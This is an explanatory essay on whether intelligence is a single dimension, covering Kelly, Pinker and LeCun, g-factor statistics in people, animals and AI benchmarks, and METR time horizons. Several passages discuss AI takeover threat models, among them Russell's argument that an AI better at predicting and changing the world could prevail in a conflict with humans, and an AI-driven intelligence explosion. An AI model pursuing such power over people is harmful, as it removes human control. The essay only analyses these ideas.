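# Kevin Kelly, Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun on whether intelligence is one dimension

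## What it means to call intelligence one dimension, and what measurements show

Kevin Kelly, Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun all reject the idea, common in writing about artificial intelligence, that intelligence is a single quantity of which a mouse has a little, a person has more, and a future machine could have more still. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues that minds do not fit on one scale. Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University, argues that intelligence is a set of mechanisms and not a single power that anyone can extrapolate. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that human intelligence is specialized, so "general intelligence" is the wrong name for it. The idea they reject supports a familiar forecast that if machines keep gaining intelligence, they will at some point pass people and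 reach superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at practically all mental tasks that matter.

The best-known version of this picture is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where a single line runs from animals through people to machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), a philosophical critique of such "linear models", collects the key passages. Bostrom placed the AI of 2014 far below the human baseline on "any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He then described a machine that reaches that baseline, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and finally far exceeds it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence requires such a line, because a curve needs a vertical axis. But Bostrom did not think that every ability follows this order.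 In the same book, he grants that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat people at arithmetic.

### Three separate denials

Kelly points to animals that outdo people at particular mental feats, and concludes that the question of which of two minds is more intelligent may have no answer. Pinker denies that a single mechanism lies behind intelligent behaviour. LeCun and his co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people are good only at the tasks that mattered to their existence, and that their intelligence feels general to them because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

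Any one of these claims could be true without the others, though people often treat them as one. A single learning mechanism can produce minds that nobody can rank, such as two copies of a neural network, one trained on chess and the other on translation. Dozens of unrelated mechanisms could all improve together from one year's machines to the next, which would make the machines easy to rank. LeCun's claim that people cover a tiny part of all possible tasks is also compatible with a scale, because a machine might cover more of them. The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues set for the field is an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do.

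### Many dimensions, and still better at everything

Suppose that three minds have the following scores, from 0 to 10, on three abilities. The figures are invented.

| | Location memory | Language | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Person | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Machine | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The squirrel beats the person at remembering where things are, and the person beats the squirrel at the rest. To rank them overall, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. With equal weights, the person wins easily. If location memory gets more than seven twelfths of the weight and the other two abilities split the remainder, the squirrel wins. The machine ranks above both under any weights, because it has the highest score in every column. One mind dominates another when it is at least as good at every ability considered and better at one or more. The machine therefore dominates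 both the squirrel and the person, even though intelligence in this example has three dimensions and no single scale.

So Kelly's denial, even if it is right, does not refute the forecast of superintelligence. Bostrom defined superintelligence as performance far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest", which is close to dominance and requires no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly proposes a profile of each AI system across ten mental faculties, and one of its hypothetical profiles is above the best of the human sample on all ten.

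Dominance also has a weakness, because it depends on which abilities are listed. If the list includes sonar, people no longer dominate bats. As the list gets longer, each mind is more likely to beat any given rival at something, and most pairs may end up with no ranking.

Anyone who wants to rank every pair must therefore supply weights. The most ambitious attempt is the universal intelligence of the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), which measures how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments:

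Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment μ is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a game, and E contains all the environments a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and it is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

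The formula gives each agent one number, so it can rank any two agents, but the ranking depends on how the formula weights environments. One agent might earn the full reward in environment X and none in Y, while another does the reverse. If the shortest programs for X and Y take 3 and 5 bits, the first agent gets 1/8 from the two environments and the second gets 1/32. Program length depends on the programming language, and a language that swapped the two lengths would reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because a preference for simplicity is an old rule of scientific inference, but another author could choose different weights.

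Chilson and Schwitzgebel turn this into a general objection, arguing that for every model that yields a precise score, another that is about as plausible yields a very different one. That seems right for the squirrel and the person. The objection doesn't apply to dominance, and it is weak where abilities rise and fall together, because most sensible weightings then produce nearly the same order. Researchers can measure whether abilities do rise and fall together.

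### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation between two tests runs from −1 to 1, and at 0, knowing a person's score on one doesn't help predict their score on the other. If many people take four tests and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the correlations form a four-by-four table with 1 down the diagonal, where each test is paired with itself, and 0.5 everywhere else.

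The first principal component is the single weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among those tested. Every pair of tests in this table has the same correlation, r, so all the tests get the same weight. If each of k tests has a variance, or spread, of 1, the total variance is k. The first component accounts for 1 + (k − 1)r of that total, which is the sum of any row of the table, so its share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For k = 4 and r = 0.5, the share is 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

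The same share can be written as r + (1 − r)/k, where r is the correlation between tests and k is the number of tests, so using fewer tests inflates the share. At a correlation of 0.5, four tests give 62.5% and twelve give 54%. Even with no correlation, four tests give 25%.

The general factor, g, summarizes the same pattern through factor analysis, which sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test and works on the variance that the tests share. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from g as a cause, meaning a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the regularity does not prove the cause, using a model with no central ability. In his model, the mind consists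 of thousands of small independent processes, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half of the processes each one uses, so their scores correlate at 0.5, exactly as in the table above.

A g found among people describes how those people differ from one another, not how general any one mind is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* calls g "a feature of the population sample". If everyone in a sample recognized faces equally well, face recognition would not affect the correlations, however much of the brain it used. Because g depends on the sample, a g found among people does not show where a squirrel or a machine would rank.

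### Animals

Researchers have looked for a general factor in animals in two ways, by comparing individuals of one species and by comparing species.

The best evidence within species comes from mice. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, reviewing earlier work, reports that the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance across repeated experiments with a battery of five learning tasks. Most birds tested so far gave similar results, though song sparrows needed two factors. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* gives a range of 30–60% across recent animal studies. It warns that the estimate changes with the tasks in the battery, and that several tasks that all rely on associative learning could look like a general ability.

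The correlations behind these shares are weak, even though the shares sound as high as the human ones. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.287. With five tasks and that average correlation, the formula gives a first component that holds about 35% of the variance. Much of what looks like a general factor in a short battery may therefore come from having so few tasks. A 2024 study of dogs, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, calls its own common factor "only a statistical construct" until further work validates it.

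Comparisons between species bear more directly on Bostrom's line. Robert Deaner and colleagues found in 2006 that some primate species consistently outperform others over a broad range of laboratory tasks, according to an account from Grand Valley State University. In 2007 they tested eight measures of brain size as predictors of this general ability, and overall brain size predicted it best. In *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014) found that most of the difference in cognitive ability between primate species lies on one general factor.

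Other primate data fit a single ranking badly. *The lemur baseline* compares three lemur species with four species of monkeys and apes on the same set of tests. Brain size varies more than 200-fold across the seven species. Apes and baboons did better on spatial tasks, but lemurs did about as well on social ones, and on the scale for understanding other minds the great apes scored below every other species except mouse lemurs. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, results from four tasks yielded two components, which explained 38.5% and 29.7% of the variance. *A Modular Mind?*, which covers 17 tasks and seven primate species, concludes that one general factor alone cannot explain the results.

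*General Intelligence in Another Primate* recommends studying variation within a species, because correlations between species can have spurious sources. For example, one species may take more readily to laboratory apparatus. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the field in 2017 and found the evidence for general intelligence in animals fairly encouraging, but the dispute over whether g is a cause or only a statistic applies to every species. On balance, the animal studies support a loose tendency for some species to do better at many tasks, but not a single ranking of species.

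### AI systems

The first component is much larger for AI models. Here the models replace the people, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, replace the mental tests. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that places models and benchmarks on a single scale. That method assumes one dimension. To test the assumption, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* fills the many gaps in the underlying scores with estimates and then applies principal component analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Zhu's data is a snapshot from July 2026. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*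 (2026) covers only cybersecurity tasks.

| Source | Sample | Method | Share of variance on the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 on; models with at least 8 scores | Principal components | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Principal components | 79.4% |
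| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks | Principal components | 95% |

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a similar pattern in an older and larger sample of 591 models. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac proposed calling this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because models train on so much of what the tests contain.

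The highest shares in the table come from the smallest or narrowest samples, as the formula would lead us to expect. The choice of benchmarks and models also affects how many factors appear. In the earlier work Zhu reviews, one analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks produced three factors, and another of 60 models on 44 benchmarks produced eight. Part of the difference comes from using different statistical rules to decide which factors to keep.

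The models in such a sample also differ from a random group of people. Krakauer points out that each model is built to improve on earlier ones, nearly all of them train on overlapping text from the internet, and laboratories optimize for known benchmarks. Later models do better than early ones at everything, so differences in release date alone produce correlation between scores. Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score the part that the release date predicts. The first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but a dominant factor remained. With 96 configurations, the size of that drop is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33). The adjustment also removes some real progress, because later models are in fact better.

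Krakauer reports a sharper change: the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% after models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived in late 2024. But the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are insufficient to confirm a second factor.

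Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain why one component dominates. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI's one clue is a small second component of borderline significance. Models that score high on it, as Anthropic's Claude models do, are good at working through long tasks with software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic concentrated on coding and got models that were exceptional at coding but not at everything, which is mild evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026)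 finds the software advantage in recent models too, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

This is more relevant to Pinker's denial than to Kelly's. A large first component is compatible with many separate mechanisms, as long as someone keeps improving them all. One number still works well as a practical summary. When Zhu held out benchmarks of paid professional work and predicted their scores from the other benchmarks, a single average accounted for 77% of the variance and three factors accounted for 81%.

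### People and machines on the same tests

All these analyses compare AI models with one another, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with humans in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and score each out of ten.

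| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Commentators usually cite this profile for its unevenness, since GPT-5's scores range from full marks to zero. But GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and higher on seven, so no weighting of the abilities could put GPT-4 ahead. The weighting does affect the totals. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally, which they call one of many possible choices. If memory storage counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 32% and GPT-4 from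 27% to 15%. *A bad definition of AGI* objects that the zeros for storage follow from a rule against external tools. Both models are well behind the current ones, and the scale stops at the level of a proficient adult, so it cannot show where a machine is better than people.

In a more recent analysis that puts people and models into one sample, a single axis no longer fits the scores. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, to the benchmark data behind Epoch AI's index. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can rank people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. A version with four axes predicted held-out scores far better than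 the one-axis index. However, only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and the fit needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis.

At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and behind human experts on abstract puzzles. Neither models nor humans led on all three axes. The fourth axis consists of old question sets that nobody has run on recent models. If the trends continue, the analysis projects that models will pass the committees of experts on practical tasks by mid-2027 and the top human performers on puzzles by mid-2028, though four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently and gave other dates. Models would then lead on all three axes, but there would still be three axes rather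 than one.

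## Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay and the replies to it

Kelly argued against a single scale of intelligence in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay *Wired* published on 25 April 2017. His blog, The Technium, carries the same text under its subtitle, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He was answering the question he heard most often at his talks, which was whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources, and humans go extinct. Kelly thinks this fear depends on five assumptions without evidence, and he answers with five claims of his own.

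| Assumption that Kelly attacks | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate. | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. |
| Developers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours. | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either. |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon. | Cost will limit the copying of human thought in other materials. |
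| Intelligence can grow without limit. | Every dimension of intelligence has a limit. |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems. | Progress also needs experiments and time, which thinking cannot replace. |

### The ladder and the disk

Kelly begins with the graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He compares its single line to a scale of loudness, on which a small animal is quiet, a genius is loud and a future machine is louder still. He thinks this repeats the old mistake of picturing evolution as a ladder, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and humans at the top. He instead uses a DNA-based chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas. Life begins at the centre of a disk and branches outwards, so every living species is on the rim. Humans are there with cockroaches, clams and bacteria, all with about three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind them.

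The disk is a good argument against the ladder as a history of life, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence. Species that have evolved for equally long can still differ in a particular ability, as cheetahs and tortoises, both on the rim, differ in speed. So Kelly needs separate evidence that species can't be ranked on a single scale of mental ability. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says that science has no measure that would do it. Comparisons between species mostly support him.

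Kelly describes a mind as a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each of which varies by degree. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, though it is dim in other ways. A calculator beats people at arithmetic. Kelly says engineers will invent kinds of thinking that no animal has, just as they built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. He thinks it is more accurate to call the results "different" than to call them smarter than us, as people will want to do.

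Kelly argues that human intelligence is not general and sits in a corner of the space of possible minds, because it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He takes from engineering the maxim that no design can be the best at everything, and concludes that an all-purpose mind would be like a Swiss Army knife, adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. He predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

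### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly moves from "intelligence is not a single dimension" to "'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept" in one sentence. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that the first claim may be true but rejects the second. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author because they are better at each of those skills. This relationship, called dominance, gives "smarter than" a clear meaning even if intelligence has several dimensions.

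Kelly's own prediction depends on this meaning. When he predicts that no one entity will do all we do better, he is predicting that no machine will dominate us, which could turn out true or false. If "smarter than humans" were meaningless, he would have nothing to predict.

A reader of the Princeton post replied that we know and can measure the skills that make up centre fielding, but may not know those that make up intelligence. The objection is fair, but it makes the comparison uncertain rather than meaningless.

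The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine could be dangerous without being better than us at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees still survive only because people allow it. The blogger Kaura makes a similar argument in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, setting aside the word "intelligence" and asking only which skills let an agent predict and change the world. An AI that was much better than people at those skills could get its way in a conflict with us, even if it were worse at remembering acorns or judging wine.

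Russell's example is the strongest reply to Kelly because it shows that the fear of superhuman AI doesn't depend on ranking intelligence by a single overall score. The fear does assume that some abilities matter much more than others for power, and nobody has a tested list of those abilities.

In 2023 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, defended the ordinary concept of intelligence. Critics had charged that predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build ever better AIs, treat intelligence as a Platonic essence. Alexander compared intelligence to physical strength, which is also a loose bundle of abilities. He argued that "strength" is still a useful word because people who do well on one measure of it tend to do well on others. He added that AI developers have found that more computing power and data improve a model at many tasks at once. The computer scientist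 Richard Sutton had called a version of this the "bitter lesson", because general methods kept beating the ones that researchers had carefully built from human expertise.

One rejoinder was that mental abilities correlate among people because nearly everyone has the same equipment, such as sight, language and long-term memory. AI systems can lack some of these entirely. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would have done very well on a written test about football but could not have played the game. There may be no good answer to whether a language model or a self-driving car is smarter. This is the same point Kelly made about the eight animals, and it holds for machines with very different designs. It is weaker for the leading language models, whose benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together.

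Another participant in that discussion thought the argument for an explosion is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities. AI research needs particular abilities, such as programming and designing experiments. If an AI with those abilities helps to build a successor that has more of them, the process can repeat whether or not the abilities add up to one quantity. However, the process only guarantees progress in the abilities that AI research needs, so on this version of the argument a machine could improve quickly at AI research and slowly at other things.

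### Which limits come from biology

Kelly's main argument for his prediction that no machine will dominate us is the maxim about trade-offs. Kaura recounts that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the maxim by linking it to the No Free Lunch theorem, the result that no learning or search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Kaura accepts that every mind faces trade-offs, but argues that many of the limits on human thought exist because we are animals. The last two rows of the table come from a reader who challenged Kaura with limits that no machine can escape.

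| Limit on human thought | Does it bind a machine? |
|---|---|
| A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright. | No. |
| The brain has to run on the energy an animal can find, and get rid of its heat. | Machines need power and cooling too, but can have far more of both. |
| Much smaller neurons would misfire at random. | No, though chips have size limits of their own. |
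| Nerve fibres carry signals slowly. | The limit for a machine is the speed of light, which is millions of times higher. |
| Evolution rewarded reproduction and getting on with a group. | No. Developers choose what to train for. |
| Sorting a list takes a minimum number of steps. | Yes. |
| A fixed amount of noisy data can teach only so much. | Yes. |

Some limits apply to every machine, but they are not set at the human level. Sorting a million names by comparing them in pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, whether a person or a computer does it. A person making one comparison a second without a break would need about seven months, while a computer needs less than a second. Kelly asks why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. Kaura points out that Kelly gives no positive evidence that it is, and the list of biological constraints is a reason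 to doubt it.

The maxim also compares designs that have the same resources. Suppose a mind's resources are a fixed number of points that it divides between two skills. A person with 10 points can reach 5 in each skill, or 10 in one and 0 in the other. A machine with 40 points can reach 20 in each. The machine still faces the trade-off, because a specialist machine with 40 points could reach 40 in one skill. But the general machine is better at both skills than any person could be, even one who put all 10 points into one skill. So Kelly's maxim might show that general machines will lose to specialized machines, but it does not show that they will lose to people.

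Hoel pictured mental abilities as sliders, mostly linked so that raising one lowers another, and cited savants as evidence, since some combine an extraordinary talent with severe difficulties. Kaura replies that most abilities correlate positively among people, and that some savants function well in general. The correlation is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it seems, because abilities could trade off within each brain and still correlate across people if some brains have more resources overall. Similarly, rich people tend to spend more than poor people on both houses and cars, although a dollar spent on a house can't be spent on a car. But this explanation also favours Kaura's conclusion, because it means that greater resources can outweigh the trade-offs.

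Software can avoid some trade-offs. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person has one fixed balance between them, while a machine might switch between modules to suit the task. Kaura admits that such switching would be hard to build. Brains also still outperform supercomputers at many low-level tasks, mainly because so many neurons work in parallel.

None of this proves that a single machine will ever beat people at everything. Kelly may be right that none will, and his comparison with physical machines still holds. But the comparison is less reassuring about machines as a group, because he grants that together they already beat us physically, and the same could become true of minds. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Kelly's own list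 of possible minds includes a global supermind made of millions of dumb ones. If such a society acted together, it would matter little that none of its members could do everything.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the best recent defence of Kelly's side. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AIs that are far above people in some ways and far below them in others. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. By that standard people are fairly narrow too. Our plans would fail almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we cannot communicate with dolphins by echolocation. Unlike Kelly, they keep the term "general intelligence", but they treat it as a matter of degree with a huge number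 of dimensions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. Their main example is image classifiers. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no person would notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers make these errors because they respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody counts as proof that people lack intelligence.

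So one absurd mistake is poor evidence that an AI is far less intelligent than we are, and a high IQ score is poor evidence that it can do everything a person with that score can. This improves on Kelly's version because people can use it to decide how to test AI systems, and because it counts equally against the claims of enthusiasts and sceptics.

They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture from ours, but this forecast is less secure. A different architecture is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but every one of them could still exceed the human level. For example, a machine might be slightly better than people at handling objects and a thousand times better at mathematics.

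### Whether AI output is doubling

Kelly's most testable claim is that AI is not improving exponentially, "no matter how you measure it". He wrote in 2017 that only the inputs, such as computing power, were growing exponentially, and that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years or even every ten.

One measure now does show regular doubling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which a curve fitted to the results predicts a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR updated in November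 2026, and says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The best models' exact horizon has become hard to determine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update for METR, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

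Kelly's claim is false of AI today. METR's series starts in 2019, so it cannot show that he was wrong in 2017, and he said at the time that things could change.

Doubling time horizons don't show that intelligence itself is doubling. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours look exponential, but counted in doublings they are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight line. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly told Kelly in 2017 that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels themselves rise steadily. The data don't show that hours are the right unit for intelligence, but hours are useful for people who want to know how much work a machine can take over.

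METR explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works alone for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean the AI can do everything a person can do in two hours, since the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed knew no more about the project than a new employee would, so they were slower than someone who worked on it every day. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

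Even within software, how hard a task is for an AI depends on more than how long it takes people. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Kelly would expect this, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a different kind of mind.

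AI models are also weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a likely reason: developers can train models by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so progress may have sped up less on other tasks.

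### What Kelly thinks now

Kelly ended the 2017 essay by admitting that he could be wrong, since someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence or find that intelligence has no limits. He put the chance of a runaway superintelligence above zero but very low, and compared it to the risk of an asteroid strike, which justifies some preparation but should not decide how we plan cities. He also agreed with the people he was criticizing that engineers should try to give AIs values that match ours.

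Kelly's main view was the same in 2026. In an October post called "Swarm Intelligence", he described a world 50 years from now that he considers likelier than "one huge AI in the sky", according to RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, an automated feed of his blog. *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (Toohey, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as proof of the thesis of *Out of Control*, his book about how complex systems grow from the bottom up.

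Kelly has since given some ground on general-purpose machines, which he had earlier likened to a Swiss Army knife that does nothing very well. In *New Units of Knowledge*, Kelly (2026) calls AI a magic genie that will do whatever we ask, and considers what happens to the economy if it can serve as a partner for any chore. He still sees a trade-off, but now it lies in how quickly, cheaply and well an AI does a task. One AI might speed through work on which another stalls, so people will turn to specialized AIs when their own would be slower, more expensive or worse. In a July 2026 note he even called the roboticist Hans Moravec's old forecast of AGI in 2028 "correct", though he added that Moravec was both right and wrong.

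## Steven Pinker's argument, from Enlightenment Now to his 2026 exchange with Scott Alexander

Unlike Kelly, who argues from the variety of minds, Pinker argues from how a mind works. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he blamed the fear of an AI takeover on two fallacies. The first is confusing intelligence with motivation, although a machine could be brilliant without wanting to rule anyone. The second is treating intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that solves any problem, of which people have more than animals and a future AI will have more than people. Popular Science published an adaptation of the passage as *We're told to fear robots*.

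Pinker instead describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", software modules that each contain knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have modules for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. A computer may share some of ours, such as recognizing faces, and have others that we lack, such as simulating the climate. Pinker therefore thinks it is nonsensical to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence".

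Pinker also argues that a real mind has to learn about the world "one domain at a time", by forming explanations and testing them, and that a faster processor doesn't remove the need for tests. He contrasts such a mind with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the location and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them.

The AI of 2018 seemed to fit this picture. Pinker called each system an idiot savant, citing a captioning program that described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. But in December 2017 the AI company DeepMind had already announced AlphaZero, a single algorithm that taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, although it needed a separately trained network for each game. Today one trained language model can translate, write software and draft contracts. Pinker could reply that such a model contains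 many gadgets, and he may be right, but then a machine made of gadgets can still be good at many things.

Pinker also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI, because it would be commercially dubious and the concept is "barely coherent". He was wrong about the projects at the time. DeepMind had long described its mission as solving intelligence, and its co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. OpenAI's charter, published two months after the book, committed the company to trying to build safe AGI directly. These projects don't prove that the concept is coherent, since people can pursue an incoherent goal, but Pinker could no longer cite a lack of interest among developers as a sign of incoherence.

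### One intelligence for every goal

In 2022 Pinker, Alexander and several others argued by email about GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and whether larger versions would stop making its silly mistakes. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, contains Pinker's side. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI.

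Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether enlarging such models is the way to build better, humanlike AI. He had good evidence that people don't think like GPT-3. It trained on half a trillion words, which he equated to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. But he pointed out that artificial systems, such as airplanes, can match or exceed natural ones while working differently. So evidence that GPT-3 is unlike us isn't evidence of a limit on what its successors can do.

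On the engineering question, Pinker thought the concept of general intelligence was meaningless. He found most accounts of AGI either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. He proposed defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy is intelligent if a team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, and it may work under professional rules but not college rules. Because goals come from outside a system and no system knows everything about its world, Pinker concluded that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

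Pinker's definition is sensible, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, replied that the rules change which strategy is best, but the same player can find good strategies under both sets of rules. The same player can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from almost the same definition and draw a more natural conclusion, that an intelligence is more general if it covers more goals and environments.

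Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a weighted sum of an agent's success across all computable environments, also answers Pinker's complaint that no logician has ever said what general intelligence would consist of. Its weights are open to dispute and no computer can calculate it exactly, but it is neither circular nor mystical. In the comments, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested a more practical standard that doesn't require omniscience: a system that could be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those people can do remotely.

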